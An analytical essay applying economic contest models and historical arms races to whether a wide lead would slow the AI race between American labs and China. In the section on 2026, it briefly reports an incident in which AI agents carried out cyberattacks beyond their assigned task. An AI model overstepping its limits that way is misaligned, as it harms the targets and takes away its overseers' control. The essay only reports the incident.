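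Fudenberg and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, argued that a follower should drop out if the leader can make sure of staying ahead until the end, even if the follower's chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's. To stay in, the follower needs some hope of becoming the favourite. If the leader can see the follower speeding up and respond in time, the follower's extra spending only provokes the leader to spend more. If the follower can jump ahead before the leader reacts, known as leapfrogging, it competes vigorously. Whether leapfrogging is possible depends on what each side can observe and on how research works.

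In 1987 Harris and Vickers set out the two standard models of a race with repeated battles. In one, the prize goes to the first side to win a set number of battles. In the other, a tug-of-war, it goes to the first side to get a set number of wins ahead. In both models, an early win can discourage the loser, even if the rivals started equal and the win was pure luck.

A best-of-three contest shows why. In this example, the prize is worth 100 and each battle is a lottery contest. If each side wins one of the first two battles, the third decides the prize, and each side spends 25 on it and expects a net gain of 25. The side that wins the first battle would therefore get 100 by winning the second and expect 25 if it lost, so winning is worth 75 to it. Winning the second battle is worth only 25 to the side that is behind, because it would still have to fight the third. Together they spend 33 on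 the first battle and 19 on the second, but 50 on the third if they reach it.

Hörner (2004), in *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead*, finds that rivalry is not always fiercest when rivals are level. In his model, two firms innovate indefinitely, and a firm's lead is the number of innovations it is ahead by. A firm that is far enough ahead invests to make its lead durable, and one that is behind invests to regain the lead. In a model in *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023), the leader's research effort rises with its lead while the follower's falls, provided the follower can't imitate immediately. Widening the gap in such a race might discourage the follower but give the leader a reason to speed up.

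Real followers don't always give way either. Doraszelski (2003) points to Celera Genomics, a company that entered the race to sequence the human genome well behind the publicly funded Human Genome Project. Celera had a draft in 2000 and, by his account, won, though it might be fairer to call the race a tie because the two announced their drafts together. Doraszelski writes that existing models could not explain what happened. In some of them, past research gave neither side an advantage, and in those with several stages, the follower gave way.

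### If one breakthrough can erase a lead

In *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) find that the two sides' total spending in a best-of-many contest or a tug-of-war stays below a fixed ceiling that is less than the prize's value, however long the series of battles. The order of wins and losses doesn't matter in these contests, so an early win counts for as much as a late one and a side can keep adding to its lead. In a long tug-of-war, a follower that is far enough behind has almost no chance of winning, even if the end is still far off.

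The outcome changes if a side has to win several battles in a row, because one loss wipes out the leader's progress. The simplest version requires two consecutive wins, as at deuce in tennis. The best-of-three contest also takes at least two wins, so the two can be compared using the same prize of 100 and lottery battles.

| | Best of three | Two wins in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the first battle | 33 | 21 |
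| Spending on a battle when one side is ahead | 19 | 32 |
| Chance that the side behind wins the prize | 12.5% | 25% |
| Expected total effort | 64 | 68 |

When two wins in a row are needed, a follower that wins a battle becomes the leader instead of drawing level. That gives it twice the chance of winning the prize and makes the leader fight harder to avoid changing places, so spending rises after the first battle. Deng and colleagues prove that as the required run of wins gets longer, total effort approaches the full value of the prize, and a lead of a few wins is worth almost nothing.

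Deng and colleagues' general condition for effort to use up nearly the whole value of the prize is that each side will almost certainly be in a very weak position at some point before the end. One model that meets this condition is a long tug-of-war in which both sides may return to the start after each battle. In another, an incumbent has a large advantage over each challenger, but changes in technology allow so many challenges that it will almost certainly lose its position at some point. A big advantage then doesn't reduce effort, because it makes incumbency more valuable to win and worse to lose. They compare this with Kodak and Nokia, which dominated film photography and basic mobile phones until the technology changed.

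If a new training method could make existing models obsolete, a lead measured in months of model quality would be insecure in the same way, and the follower would have reason to keep spending while it waited for the next change. A lead in compute is probably more durable. A new method might bring the two sides' models level, but the side with more chips could still run more experiments with it, unless the method greatly reduced the need for chips. The players in this model start as equals, so it does not show how a permanently handicapped follower would behave. High total effort also does not mean that a race is fast, since the two sides may spread their spending over many rounds.

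### Does the follower know it is behind?

A follower can't be discouraged by a gap it doesn't know about. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) study two states developing a dangerous technology. Each state has a fixed capability and decides how much of it to give up for safety, and the rest is its performance in the race. The paper measures how far states cut safety to compete rather than their total effort, but information plays much the same role.

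If capabilities are public, states that are far apart compete less, and states that are close cut safety sharply. If each state knows only its own capability, it has to make the same choice whether its rival is close or far away. Neither state can then see a wide gap, so the leader isn't reassured by it and the follower doesn't stop because of it. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite earlier work by Bimpikis and colleagues in which a competitor that learns it is far behind may stop pursuing the prize.

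Publicity can also make a race more dangerous, because it reveals when the race is close. In one case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information is safer than secrecy until their measure of decisiveness reaches 6. At that level, a performance edge of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time when capabilities range from 0 to 1.44. In more decisive races, competitors who know a rival is close cut so many corners that secrecy is safer.

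The historical cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues use are less convincing than their model. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were producing missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building faster. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the boast didn't slow the United States because the Soviet Union never demonstrated the lead it claimed. But the launch of Sputnik in 1957 was a public demonstration, and the United States sped up after that too. They explain the American response to Sputnik by saying that the gap was small, which is easier to judge in hindsight. In both cases a rich state thought it was behind and believed it could catch up.

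Their example of a visible gap that did discourage racing comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries such as Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons but did not race with powers whose arsenals were public knowledge. They also had other reasons to hold back, since treaty members received civilian nuclear technology and a weapons programme risked international retaliation. The case is consistent with the gap discouraging these countries, but it can't show how much of their restraint the gap caused.

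Leaders can also misjudge the gap. During the Second World War, the United States did not know how close Germany was to building an atomic bomb. Albert Einstein, who had urged Roosevelt to take the possibility seriously, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail.

AI companies publish test results for the models they release, so a rival can see part of the gap. It can't easily see unreleased models or how much compute a lab is using for research. A leader that wanted to discourage its rival would have to reveal enough to convince it of the lead, but a demonstration also shows that something is possible and may suggest how to do it. Secrecy prevents a follower from learning from the leader's work, but it can also keep the follower from realizing that it has little chance of catching up.

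## Does the leader slow down once it is far ahead?

If a follower gives up, the frontier barely slows unless the leader slows down too. In the standard models the leader does, but real competitors may not, and a company far ahead of China may still have a close rival at home.

### Favourites in the laboratory

*Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests* (March and Sahm, 2016) tested the lottery model on 192 students in Munich. In each of 30 rounds, students played in random pairs, and each had 600 points to spend on lottery tickets for a prize. The prize was 200 points in the first 20 rounds and 1,000 in the last ten. In half of the sessions, every student got one ticket per point. In the other half, one student in each pair got two, which is equivalent to doubling the other student's costs.

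In theory, both students should spend 11% less in the uneven contest than in the even one. The table compares this prediction with their average spending in the later rounds, after some practice.

| | Prize of 200: theory | Prize of 200: actual | Prize of 1,000: theory | Prize of 1,000: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched students | 50 | 60.3 | 250 | 260.3 |
| Stronger student | 44.4 | 58.7 | 222.2 | 259.0 |
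| Weaker student | 44.4 | 54.0 | 222.2 | 191.2 |

With the large prize, the weaker students spent 27% less than evenly matched ones, while the stronger students spent almost the same amount. Total effort fell by 14%, slightly more than the theory predicts, but nearly all of the drop came from the weaker students. With the small prize, the weaker students spent 10% less, a difference that was statistically significant only after March and Sahm adjusted for the students' characteristics.

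March and Sahm suggest that favourites keep spending because they expect to win and would be disappointed to lose. They warn that pointing out the differences between contestants may therefore reduce wasteful effort less than economists had assumed.

The weaker students' discouragement may also have been partly temporary. With the large prize, they spent an average of 155 points in the first three rounds and 230 in the last three. But the students swapped roles halfway, and the more cautious half played the weaker role first, so part of the increase may be due to the change of players rather than to learning.

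A larger advantage might make the favourite relax. March and Sahm cite an experiment by Rockenbach and Waligora in which favourites kept up their effort with a twofold advantage, but both sides cut back when it was fourfold. In another experiment, by Fonseca, both sides cut back when the advantage was about 2.3 to 1, but the prize was only 20 pence. Experiments with students playing for a few euros are weak evidence about how governments behave. Still, the favourites in Munich had one rival and knew exactly how large their advantage was, which should have made it easy to relax.

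### Rivals at home

A leading American AI company's closest competitor is usually another American company. In a September 2026 newsletter essay, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto argues that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that other companies will struggle to catch up.

In the lottery contest, a close domestic rival can change the discouragement effect. Suppose two American companies and one Chinese company compete for a prize worth 100 to each. The total progress of n companies is (n − 1) × 100 divided by the sum of their unit costs. If every company has a unit cost of 1, total progress is 66.7 and each company spends 22.2.

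If chip controls double the Chinese company's unit cost, total progress falls to 200/4, or 50, and the Chinese company drops out. At that cost, it would have stayed in against only one American rival. The two American companies now spend 25 each, an eighth more than before, because with one fewer competitor each extra unit of effort raises their chances more. Total effort falls by a quarter, but the frontier speeds up. Tighter controls would have no further effect, since the Chinese company already spends nothing.

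In the all-pay auction, two evenly matched companies together spend the full value of the prize on average, with or without a third company, so even total effort stays the same.

### Three labs and no foreign rival

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing labs in one country, with no foreign rivals. It therefore shows how fast the domestic race might run if the country's lead were unlimited.

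Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studies what he calls the takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses what share of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers. A lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but its speed adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three labs' gains.

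| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs, prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule sets the same research share for every lab, chosen to maximise their joint payoff. That share is 0.06%, so the labs almost stop capability research. They finish only because their compute doubles every six months and better models speed up the research. If the rule could delay them by at most 12 months, the best share would be 7.7%, and the chance of catastrophe would be 47%.

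Racing labs go faster because delay costs each of them more than it costs the group. In Gan's model, a racing lab will accept a month's delay only if it reduces the total hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With three labs, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the threshold is about 8.3%. Under a common rule it is only r, because the labs slow down together and none loses ground to another. Most of the difference comes from the contest for the prize, and the rest from each lab counting only a third of the hazard its own speed creates.

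The contest's share of the extra danger depends on which of the two causes Gan removes first. If he removes the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap to the common rule's 6%. If he first makes each lab count all of the hazard it creates, removing the contest afterwards closes only 39% of the gap. The average is 65%, but no single figure is the right one because the two causes multiply each other. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%.

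One cautious lab doesn't change much. If only one lab adopts the research share set by the common rule, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, but that drop is about a quarter of what a rule binding all three would achieve, because an accident at either of the other labs would still harm them all. A voluntary promise by all three wouldn't last, since each would gain by breaking it.

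These results rest on assumed scenarios. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. He also assumes that racing labs put half their compute into capability research, and sets the strength of the contest to produce that share. The contest is bound to look important, because the model's other reasons for haste are too weak to produce such a fast race. If the takeoff period were shorter than about 13 months, or the chance of catastrophe below about 12%, no strength of contest would lead labs to put half their compute into capability research. The model is better evidence that labs can race hard without a foreign rival than that a common rule would gain 51 months.

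### How long could the leader stop?

The buffer argument is less demanding, because it requires only that the leader have time to spare. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a foreign follower six months behind, which is close to ChinaTalk's estimate for Chinese labs. In this model, the leader could halt for 12 months before the follower overtook it.

The halt can outlast the lead because of drafting, which Gan models as diffusion. It supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start. Once the leader stops, the follower has less left to learn each month and must rely more on its own research. If everyone's research speed is constant and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader halts, then

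catch-up time = lead × (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u.

A follower that learns nothing from the leader (u = 0) closes a six-month gap in six months. At u = 3.9, it takes 12 months. The 12-month figure is an assumption, again from the AI Futures Project, and Gan works backwards from it to infer the amount of diffusion. If the follower depends less on the leader than this implies, the leader has less time.

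Among followers that start at the same speed, those that rely more on diffusion take longer to catch up. But faster diffusion still helps any follower, so a government can gain time by slowing diffusion. Halving the rate of diffusion, for instance by better guarding algorithms, lengthens the catch-up time to 14.9 months. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter, which represents chip restrictions, lengthens it to 13.5 months. Gan doesn't model the cost or feasibility of either policy.

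Compute growth shortens the available time even if neither side's models improve. Suppose both countries agree to stop improving their models but keep adding chips. If the follower secretly resumed work after a year, it would need only 8.6 months to reach the leader's level, and after two years only 5.7. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need 4.4 months even at the start of the halt, without learning anything from the leader. How long the leader can wait therefore depends on the follower's compute as well as on how many months behind its models are.

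A leader can also slow down without stopping. Under the common rule from Gan's three-lab model, with 0.06% of compute going to capability research, the follower would overtake after about 14 months. With 0.85%, the leader would stay ahead until it finished, after 47 months, though its lead would be almost gone by then. In these scenarios, even a six-month lead would allow the leader to take much longer than the 18 months of the three-lab race. Competition among the labs prevents them from using that extra time, and a wider lead over the follower wouldn't remove that competition.

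### When the gap is too wide for a deal

Widening the gap can also take away the leader's reason to negotiate. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states that decide in each period whether to do AI research. Research costs money. It sometimes produces a useful discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. Any discovery might also be a decisive breakthrough, which would bring lasting benefits to the state that makes it first and lasting harm to the other.

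The states can avoid a race by agreeing to share technology. The follower stops its research, and each time the leader makes a discovery it hands over an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to acting in their own interest, which may mean racing. Under the deal, the leader knows it will reach the breakthrough first, the follower gets useful technology without paying for research, and both face fewer accidents.

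What the gap does depends on how valuable ordinary discoveries are:

- If they are worth little, a follower that is far enough behind gives up on its own. Stafford and Trager call this the "Hopeless Laggard" effect, and it is a form of the discouragement effect.
- If they are worth more, the follower keeps researching without a deal, however far behind it is. When accidents are costly enough, the leader will share technology even with a distant follower to prevent them. When they are not, and the stakes of the breakthrough are high, a deal may be possible only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. This is the "Goldilocks" effect.
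- If they are worth too much, the states race whatever the gap.

In one Goldilocks example, the states reach a deal only if the follower is two discoveries behind. At a gap of one, the follower has too good a chance of winning to give up. At three or more, the leader is so likely to win anyway that it prefers to keep its technology. The deal requires high stakes because they make the leader take even a modest threat seriously. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 per period, the leader refuses to share at any gap.

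Paying the follower to stay out can fail for a similar reason. The gap grows while the follower is idle, so the leader eventually has no reason to keep paying. The follower foresees this and refuses the deal at the start. If the leader shares technology, the follower stays close enough to resume the race, so the leader still has a reason to keep its word. Patell and Guest (2026) describe a related problem in *Demonstrating Restraint*. A country certain to gain overwhelming power from AI would struggle to convince others that it will never use that power against them, because it may lose little by breaking its earlier promises.

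The Goldilocks case conflicts with the advice to make the gap as wide as possible. Anthropic urges the United States and its allies not to make it easier for China to catch up. Following that advice could end the race in the Hopeless Laggard case. In the Goldilocks case, it could widen the gap beyond the range where a deal is possible, leaving a follower that still races and a leader with no interest in bargaining. The Hopeless Laggard case is less likely because AI already has many profitable uses, which give a follower reasons to continue even if it expects to lose.

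Stafford and Trager use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as their example. They say the superpowers agreed to share civilian nuclear technology because several countries were close to being able to build a bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues used the same treaty to argue that a large, visible gap deters racing. The history fits both readings, since the countries that joined were far behind the superpowers but some could have built weapons within about a decade.

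Even a successful deal wouldn't slow the leader in this model. Only the follower stops, while the leader continues its research until it reaches the breakthrough. The deal still reduces spending and accidents, and it removes the chance that the follower gets there first.

Gan's two-country paper considers an agreement under which both sides halt. A wider lead gives the leader more time to respond if the follower cheats, but a stronger leader would probably also do better in an open race, which leaves the follower with less to gain from the agreement. In Gan's example, both countries would keep paying for the necessary monitoring for 18.9 months if each expected half of the control in an open race. If the leader expected 55%, this would fall to 10.8 months.

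### What American companies said and did in 2026

Amodei gave the danger as his reason for urging the industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and The Indian Express reports that he attributed this partly to AI systems helping to build their successors. He also cited an incident in which OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that went beyond their assigned task. He warned that within six to 12 months, more capable agents that behaved this way could do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage.

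Amodei proposed three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to check whether the companies follow their own safety practices. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The limits agreed among companies come closest to Gan's common rule, but Amodei conceded that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Agreements between competitors can break antitrust law, even if their purpose is safety.

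Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and said his company had been discussing it for weeks. According to Alberto, OpenAI also promised to admit independent evaluators, and Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. In Gan's model, each lab gains from a rule that binds them all, so we would expect competitors to want to slow down together. The model also implies that each lab would gain by breaking a voluntary rule.

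On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They committed to internal safety controls, a team to check that these work, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. Gan notes that the accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Safer methods might even encourage the labs to go faster. In Gan's model, when every lab's safety share rises from 5% to 25%, the racing labs raise capability research from 50% to 75% of compute. The chance of catastrophe falls to 54%, but it would fall to 4% with the same safety share under a common rule.

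People use the lead over China to argue both for and against slowing down. Amodei treats it as a limit on how far to slow down, while Alberto concludes that China is so far behind that the West could slow down without losing its dominance. But according to Kumari, President Trump argued that the United States was ahead and could not risk losing that lead.

Some technology executives had used the rivalry to argue for speed before 2026. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, attended Trump's inauguration in 2025 and the next day ran a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell the president that America must win the "AI War". In an essay opposing safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen called a Chinese victory the greatest single risk of AI. Neither man treated an American lead as a reason to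 slow down.

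## What if losing is worse than missing the prize?

In the models so far, a side that drops out gets nothing and loses nothing. That assumption suits a patent race better than a contest between states. If China gave up on AI, it would save its money, but it would still have to live with an America that had won. The United States would face the same problem if it gave up.

A loser penalty, L, represents this harm. Each side gains V if it wins and suffers L if its rival wins. Suppose that spending x in an all-pay auction gives a side a probability p of winning. Its average payoff is

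pV − (1 − p)L − x = −L + p(V + L) − x.

The −L on the right doesn't depend on what the side spends, so it doesn't affect its decision. The rest is the payoff from an ordinary all-pay auction for a prize of V + L, so each side spends as if the prize were worth the whole difference between winning and losing. *Extremism Drives Out Moderation* (Klose and Kovenock, 2012) defines a contestant's reach in the same way, as the most it would spend to win rather than let a particular rival win.

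With V = 100 and L = 60, evenly matched rivals together spend 160, which is more than the prize is worth. Each expects to end up 60 worse off than if the contest had never happened. Dropping out wouldn't help, because a side that drops out loses the same 60.

The earlier formulas still hold with V + L in place of V. Total effort is V + L − h when the leader has a head start of h, and (V + L)·c₁/c₂ when the leader's unit cost is c₁ and the follower's is c₂. Under a binding cap of m, total effort is still m.

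| | Total effort, no penalty | Total effort, L = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched | 100 | 160 |
| Head start of 50 | 50 | 110 |
| Head start of 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Follower's cost doubled | 50 | 80 |
| Follower capped at 50 | 50 | 50 |

A head start of 100 would end a race for the prize alone, but when losing also carries the penalty, ending the race takes a head start of 160. With a head start of 100, the two sides still spend an average of 60 in total. The follower stays out about five times in eight and otherwise spends between 100 and 160, winning about 30% of the time overall. The lead still slows the frontier, which advances by about 20 on average, compared with 107 in an even race.

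A handicap works better than a head start when the sides fear losing. A head start of 50 removes 50 units of effort however strong that fear is, while doubling the follower's cost halves whatever effort the sides would have made. In the lottery contest, though, even a doubled cost leaves total effort at 71 when L is 60, compared with 50 in an even lottery contest without the penalty.

### The reward for escaping a cap

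Under the cap, the penalty for losing leaves average total effort at 50 but shifts some of it from the follower to the leader. The leader now has more to lose, so it reaches the cap more often, and its average effort rises from 37.5 to 42. The follower's average falls from 12.5 to 8, and its chance of winning falls from 12.5% to 5%.

The leader still never spends more than 50. If the follower secretly evaded the cap, it could win for certain by spending slightly more than 50. It would gain the prize V and avoid the penalty L, so evading the cap would be worth V + L − m, which is 50 without the penalty and 110 with it. Lowering the cap to 20 would cut total effort to 20 but raise the value of evading it to 140.

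The follower would pay up to that amount to smugglers, to spies or, as China does, to its own chip industry. The m in the formula excludes this spending, so a tight cap could reduce spending on AI while increasing spending on ways around the cap. Getting around the cap helps the follower only if the leader doesn't notice or can't respond in time. If the leader responds, the race is even again, total effort returns to 160, and the follower is no better off than under the cap.

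### Contests in which everyone cares who wins

Economists studied this kind of stake long before anyone applied it to AI. In *A Generalized Model of Rent-Seeking Behavior*, Linster (1993) gave each contestant a separate value for every possible winner, so losing to one rival could be worse than losing to another. With two contestants, this is equivalent to adding L. With three, it also matters which rival each contestant would least like to see win.

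In the earlier example, two American companies and one Chinese company have equal costs, and the prize is worth 100 to each. If each company cares only about its own victory, each spends 22 in a lottery contest. But suppose each American company values a victory by the other at 50 and a Chinese victory at zero. By Linster's formulas, which Klose and Kovenock report, each American company then cuts its spending to 16 because it can rely partly on the other to beat the Chinese company. The Chinese company raises its spending to 24, and its chance of winning rises from 33% to 43%. Total spending falls from 67 to 57. A shared fear of a foreign winner can therefore make domestic rivals try less hard, although real companies may care much less about which country wins.

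In the all-pay auction, Klose and Kovenock (2015) find an equilibrium of this contest in which one of the two friendly companies stays out and the remaining two companies spend the full 100 between them. When two of three contestants particularly dislike the thought of each other winning, only those two compete and the moderate third drops out. Klose and Kovenock's paper, *The all-pay auction with complete information and identity-dependent externalities*, shows that the standard equilibrium survives when such feelings are weak, but that strong ones can overturn well-established results.

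*How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) draws on the case of Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. The United States and Russia had no use for the weapons but didn't want anyone else to get them. Ukraine agreed to give them up, and in 1994 the United States provided $350 million in economic aid, $350 million for dismantling and a further $200 million. Jehiel and colleagues assume that a buyer who refuses to take part still suffers if a rival gets the object. They show that when buyers fear one another enough, the seller earns most by taking their money and selling to nobody.

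In the even contest above, each side expects to lose 60, so having neither side get the prize is worth 60 to each. Fear of losing makes a joint halt more valuable but also riskier to join, because a side that keeps its word suffers L if its rival cheats and wins. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can either race or pause, and find that a harsher defeat makes a mutual pause harder to sustain. In their model, a mutual pause is easier to sustain when a state that loses safely gets a larger part of the winner's benefit.

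### When the lead itself is frightening

The calculations above treat L as fixed, but a rival ten years ahead may be more alarming than one ten months ahead. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is positive. On that measure, every advance by the leader makes the follower less secure, even if the follower's own systems are as good as before.

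Suppose that the penalty starts at 60 and grows by k for each unit of head start, for both sides. Total effort is then

V + 60 + kh − h = V + 60 − (1 − k)h.

A wider lead reduces total effort only if the penalty grows by less than one unit for each unit of lead (k < 1). If k is ½, a head start of 100 leaves total effort at 110 instead of 60. If k is 1, total effort is 160 whatever the lead. If k is 1½, the same head start raises total effort to 210.

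The lead seems more likely to frighten only the follower, and the condition is then stricter. The follower has more at stake than the leader, which offsets part of its disadvantage. For small leads, total effort begins to rise once k passes about two thirds. It takes more fear to cancel the drop in total effort from a handicap. If doubling the follower's cost also frightened both sides, L would have to rise from 60 to 220 before total effort returned to 160.

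Scholars of international relations would call this a security dilemma, in which one state tries to protect itself, another sees that as a threat and responds in kind, and both end up less safe. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* that talk of an AI race helps to create one. In their account, American politicians use the supposed race to justify building faster, Chinese officials see the building as hostile and invest more, and that investment then seems to confirm that the race was real.

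Arbel and Tokson also argue that AI has no finish line and that knowledge leaks so quickly that leading for a while brings little reward, which suggests that the penalty for losing should be small. A lead would last only if the leader used it to conquer its rival, destroy its ability to do AI research or threaten it with annihilation. On this view, the follower's fear of losing depends mostly on what it expects the leader to do with a temporary lead. A government that wants a buffer for safety work would restrict the same chips as one that wants to subjugate its rival, so the follower can't tell from the restrictions alone which kind it faces.

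Fear may also grow in jumps. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite analysts who worry that advanced AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile shield. Either would remove a nuclear state's ability to retaliate. Others think countermeasures would defeat such systems. Still, a follower might tolerate a rival with somewhat better models but become desperate when it seemed about to lose its nuclear deterrent. Then k could be well above 1, even if it had been close to zero before. A desperate follower might also attack instead of spending more.

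L presumably has some limit. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models a race in which defeat by another state is as bad as nuclear war or a takeover by AI, but concedes that this is unrealistic because governments would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by machines. However, Rendall and colleagues quote the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which suggests that some people would prefer destruction to defeat.

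### The Soviet bomb

In August 1945 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, dropped two on Japan. The Soviet Union had run a bomb project since 1943, but its main laboratory had fewer than a hundred staff in the spring of 1944. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of a crash programme. The CIA estimated in 1950 that between 330,000 and 460,000 people worked on it, most in uranium mining. The Manhattan Project had employed about 125,000 at its peak.

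The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. By then the American stockpile had grown from a handful of bombs to roughly 200, and the growing gap had not discouraged Stalin. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* reports that Stalin told his managers that Hiroshima had destroyed the balance of power and that a Soviet bomb would remove a great danger. That remark closely describes a loser penalty, though it comes from a later recollection.

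Other explanations fit too. Hiroshima proved that the bomb worked, which made investing in one less risky. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, had given Moscow details of the plutonium bomb's design, so the Soviets had less work to do. The war's end freed people and materials. The second country to build a bomb also still gains prestige and protection, so Stalin might have wanted one even if he hadn't feared the Americans. Proof that the bomb worked seems the weakest of these as a full explanation, because Soviet spies had reported on the American project for years. Hiroshima's new information was that the United States would use the weapon.

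### Germany gives up at sea

The naval race between Britain and Germany is a better case for discouragement. Germany set out to build a large battle fleet under laws passed in 1898 and 1900. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which made every older battleship obsolete, including Britain's own, and so wiped out much of Britain's lead. From 1908 Germany began four large warships a year. Britain responded with eight in its 1909 programme.

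| Naval budget (£ million, approximate) | 1900 | 1910 | 1914 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 29 | 40 | 47 |
| Germany | 7 | 21 | 22 |

In March 1912 Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, announced that Britain would keep 60% more dreadnoughts than Germany and would build two extra ships for each one Germany added to its plans. Germany slowed to two or three large warships a year. In early 1913 Admiral Tirpitz, who had designed the German fleet, said he could accept a ratio of about 16 British ships to 10 German ones. Germany had more or less stopped trying to catch up, but Britain had not relaxed, and its naval budget rose by another £7 million between 1910 and 1914.

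Churchill called the German fleet a "luxury" for Germany and the British fleet a necessity for Britain, which imported much of its food. In the model, a difference like this can reduce total effort. Suppose two states have equal costs and compete for a prize worth 100, but only one would suffer a penalty of 60 if it lost. That state spends 50 on average, while the other spends only 31 because it expects its rival to try harder. Their total effort is 81, compared with 100 if neither faced a penalty. Like other inequalities between the states, a penalty for only one of them discourages the state with less at stake.

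But Germany had other reasons to slow down. Its 1908 naval law already scheduled fewer new ships from 1912. Germany faced its main enemies, France and Russia, on land, and it expanded its army in 1912 and 1913. The government also struggled to raise taxes, and a fight over how to pay for the navy and other spending helped bring down Chancellor Bülow in 1909. British persistence probably made the navy easier to sacrifice, but Germany might have slowed down anyway.

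### Dissuading China

From 2001 the United States made it official policy to discourage rivals from competing militarily. The Pentagon's defence review of that year listed dissuading future military competition among its goals. The National Security Strategy of 2002 promised American forces "strong enough to dissuade potential adversaries from pursuing a military build-up" in the hope of equalling or surpassing the United States.

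China's military build-up continued. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that American military spending was about 12 times China's in 2001 and about three times in 2024. At market exchange rates, China's spending grew from about $27 billion to about $314 billion. The follower narrowed the ratio even though the leader's spending also grew, from about $330 billion to almost $1 trillion.

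This doesn't show that American strength provoked the build-up. China's military budget stayed at roughly 2% of national income or less throughout the period, so economic growth explains most of the increase. The build-up also began before 2001. American precision weapons in the 1991 Gulf War had impressed Chinese officers, and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the waters around Taiwan during a crisis in 1996. Much of the increase in American military spending paid for wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, which did little to widen the lead over China.

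Supporters of dissuasion can also point out that China spent years investing in missiles and submarines that could keep American ships away from its coast, instead of copying the American fleet of aircraft carriers. The American lead may have discouraged China from competing where that lead was largest, while leaving it plenty of cheaper ways to compete. In AI, a follower short of chips could likewise focus on efficiency or on applications that don't need the largest models.

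### How Chinese leaders see second place

None of these cases isolates the effect of fear, but they suggest that a lead is more likely to discourage a follower that could tolerate losing. The effect of a lead on China therefore depends heavily on whether its leaders see AI as Stalin saw the bomb or as Germany came to see its battle fleet.

President Xi Jinping's speech to a Politburo study session in April 2025 offers some support for both readings. As *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports, Xi called AI a "strategic technology", urged officials to master high-end chips and basic software, and warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". He probably would not talk this way if he were indifferent to coming second. But according to the official account of the session, officials were also told to be "strongly oriented toward applications". This suggests he wanted AI in factories,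 hospitals and government offices, where a country can benefit a great deal without having the world's best model.

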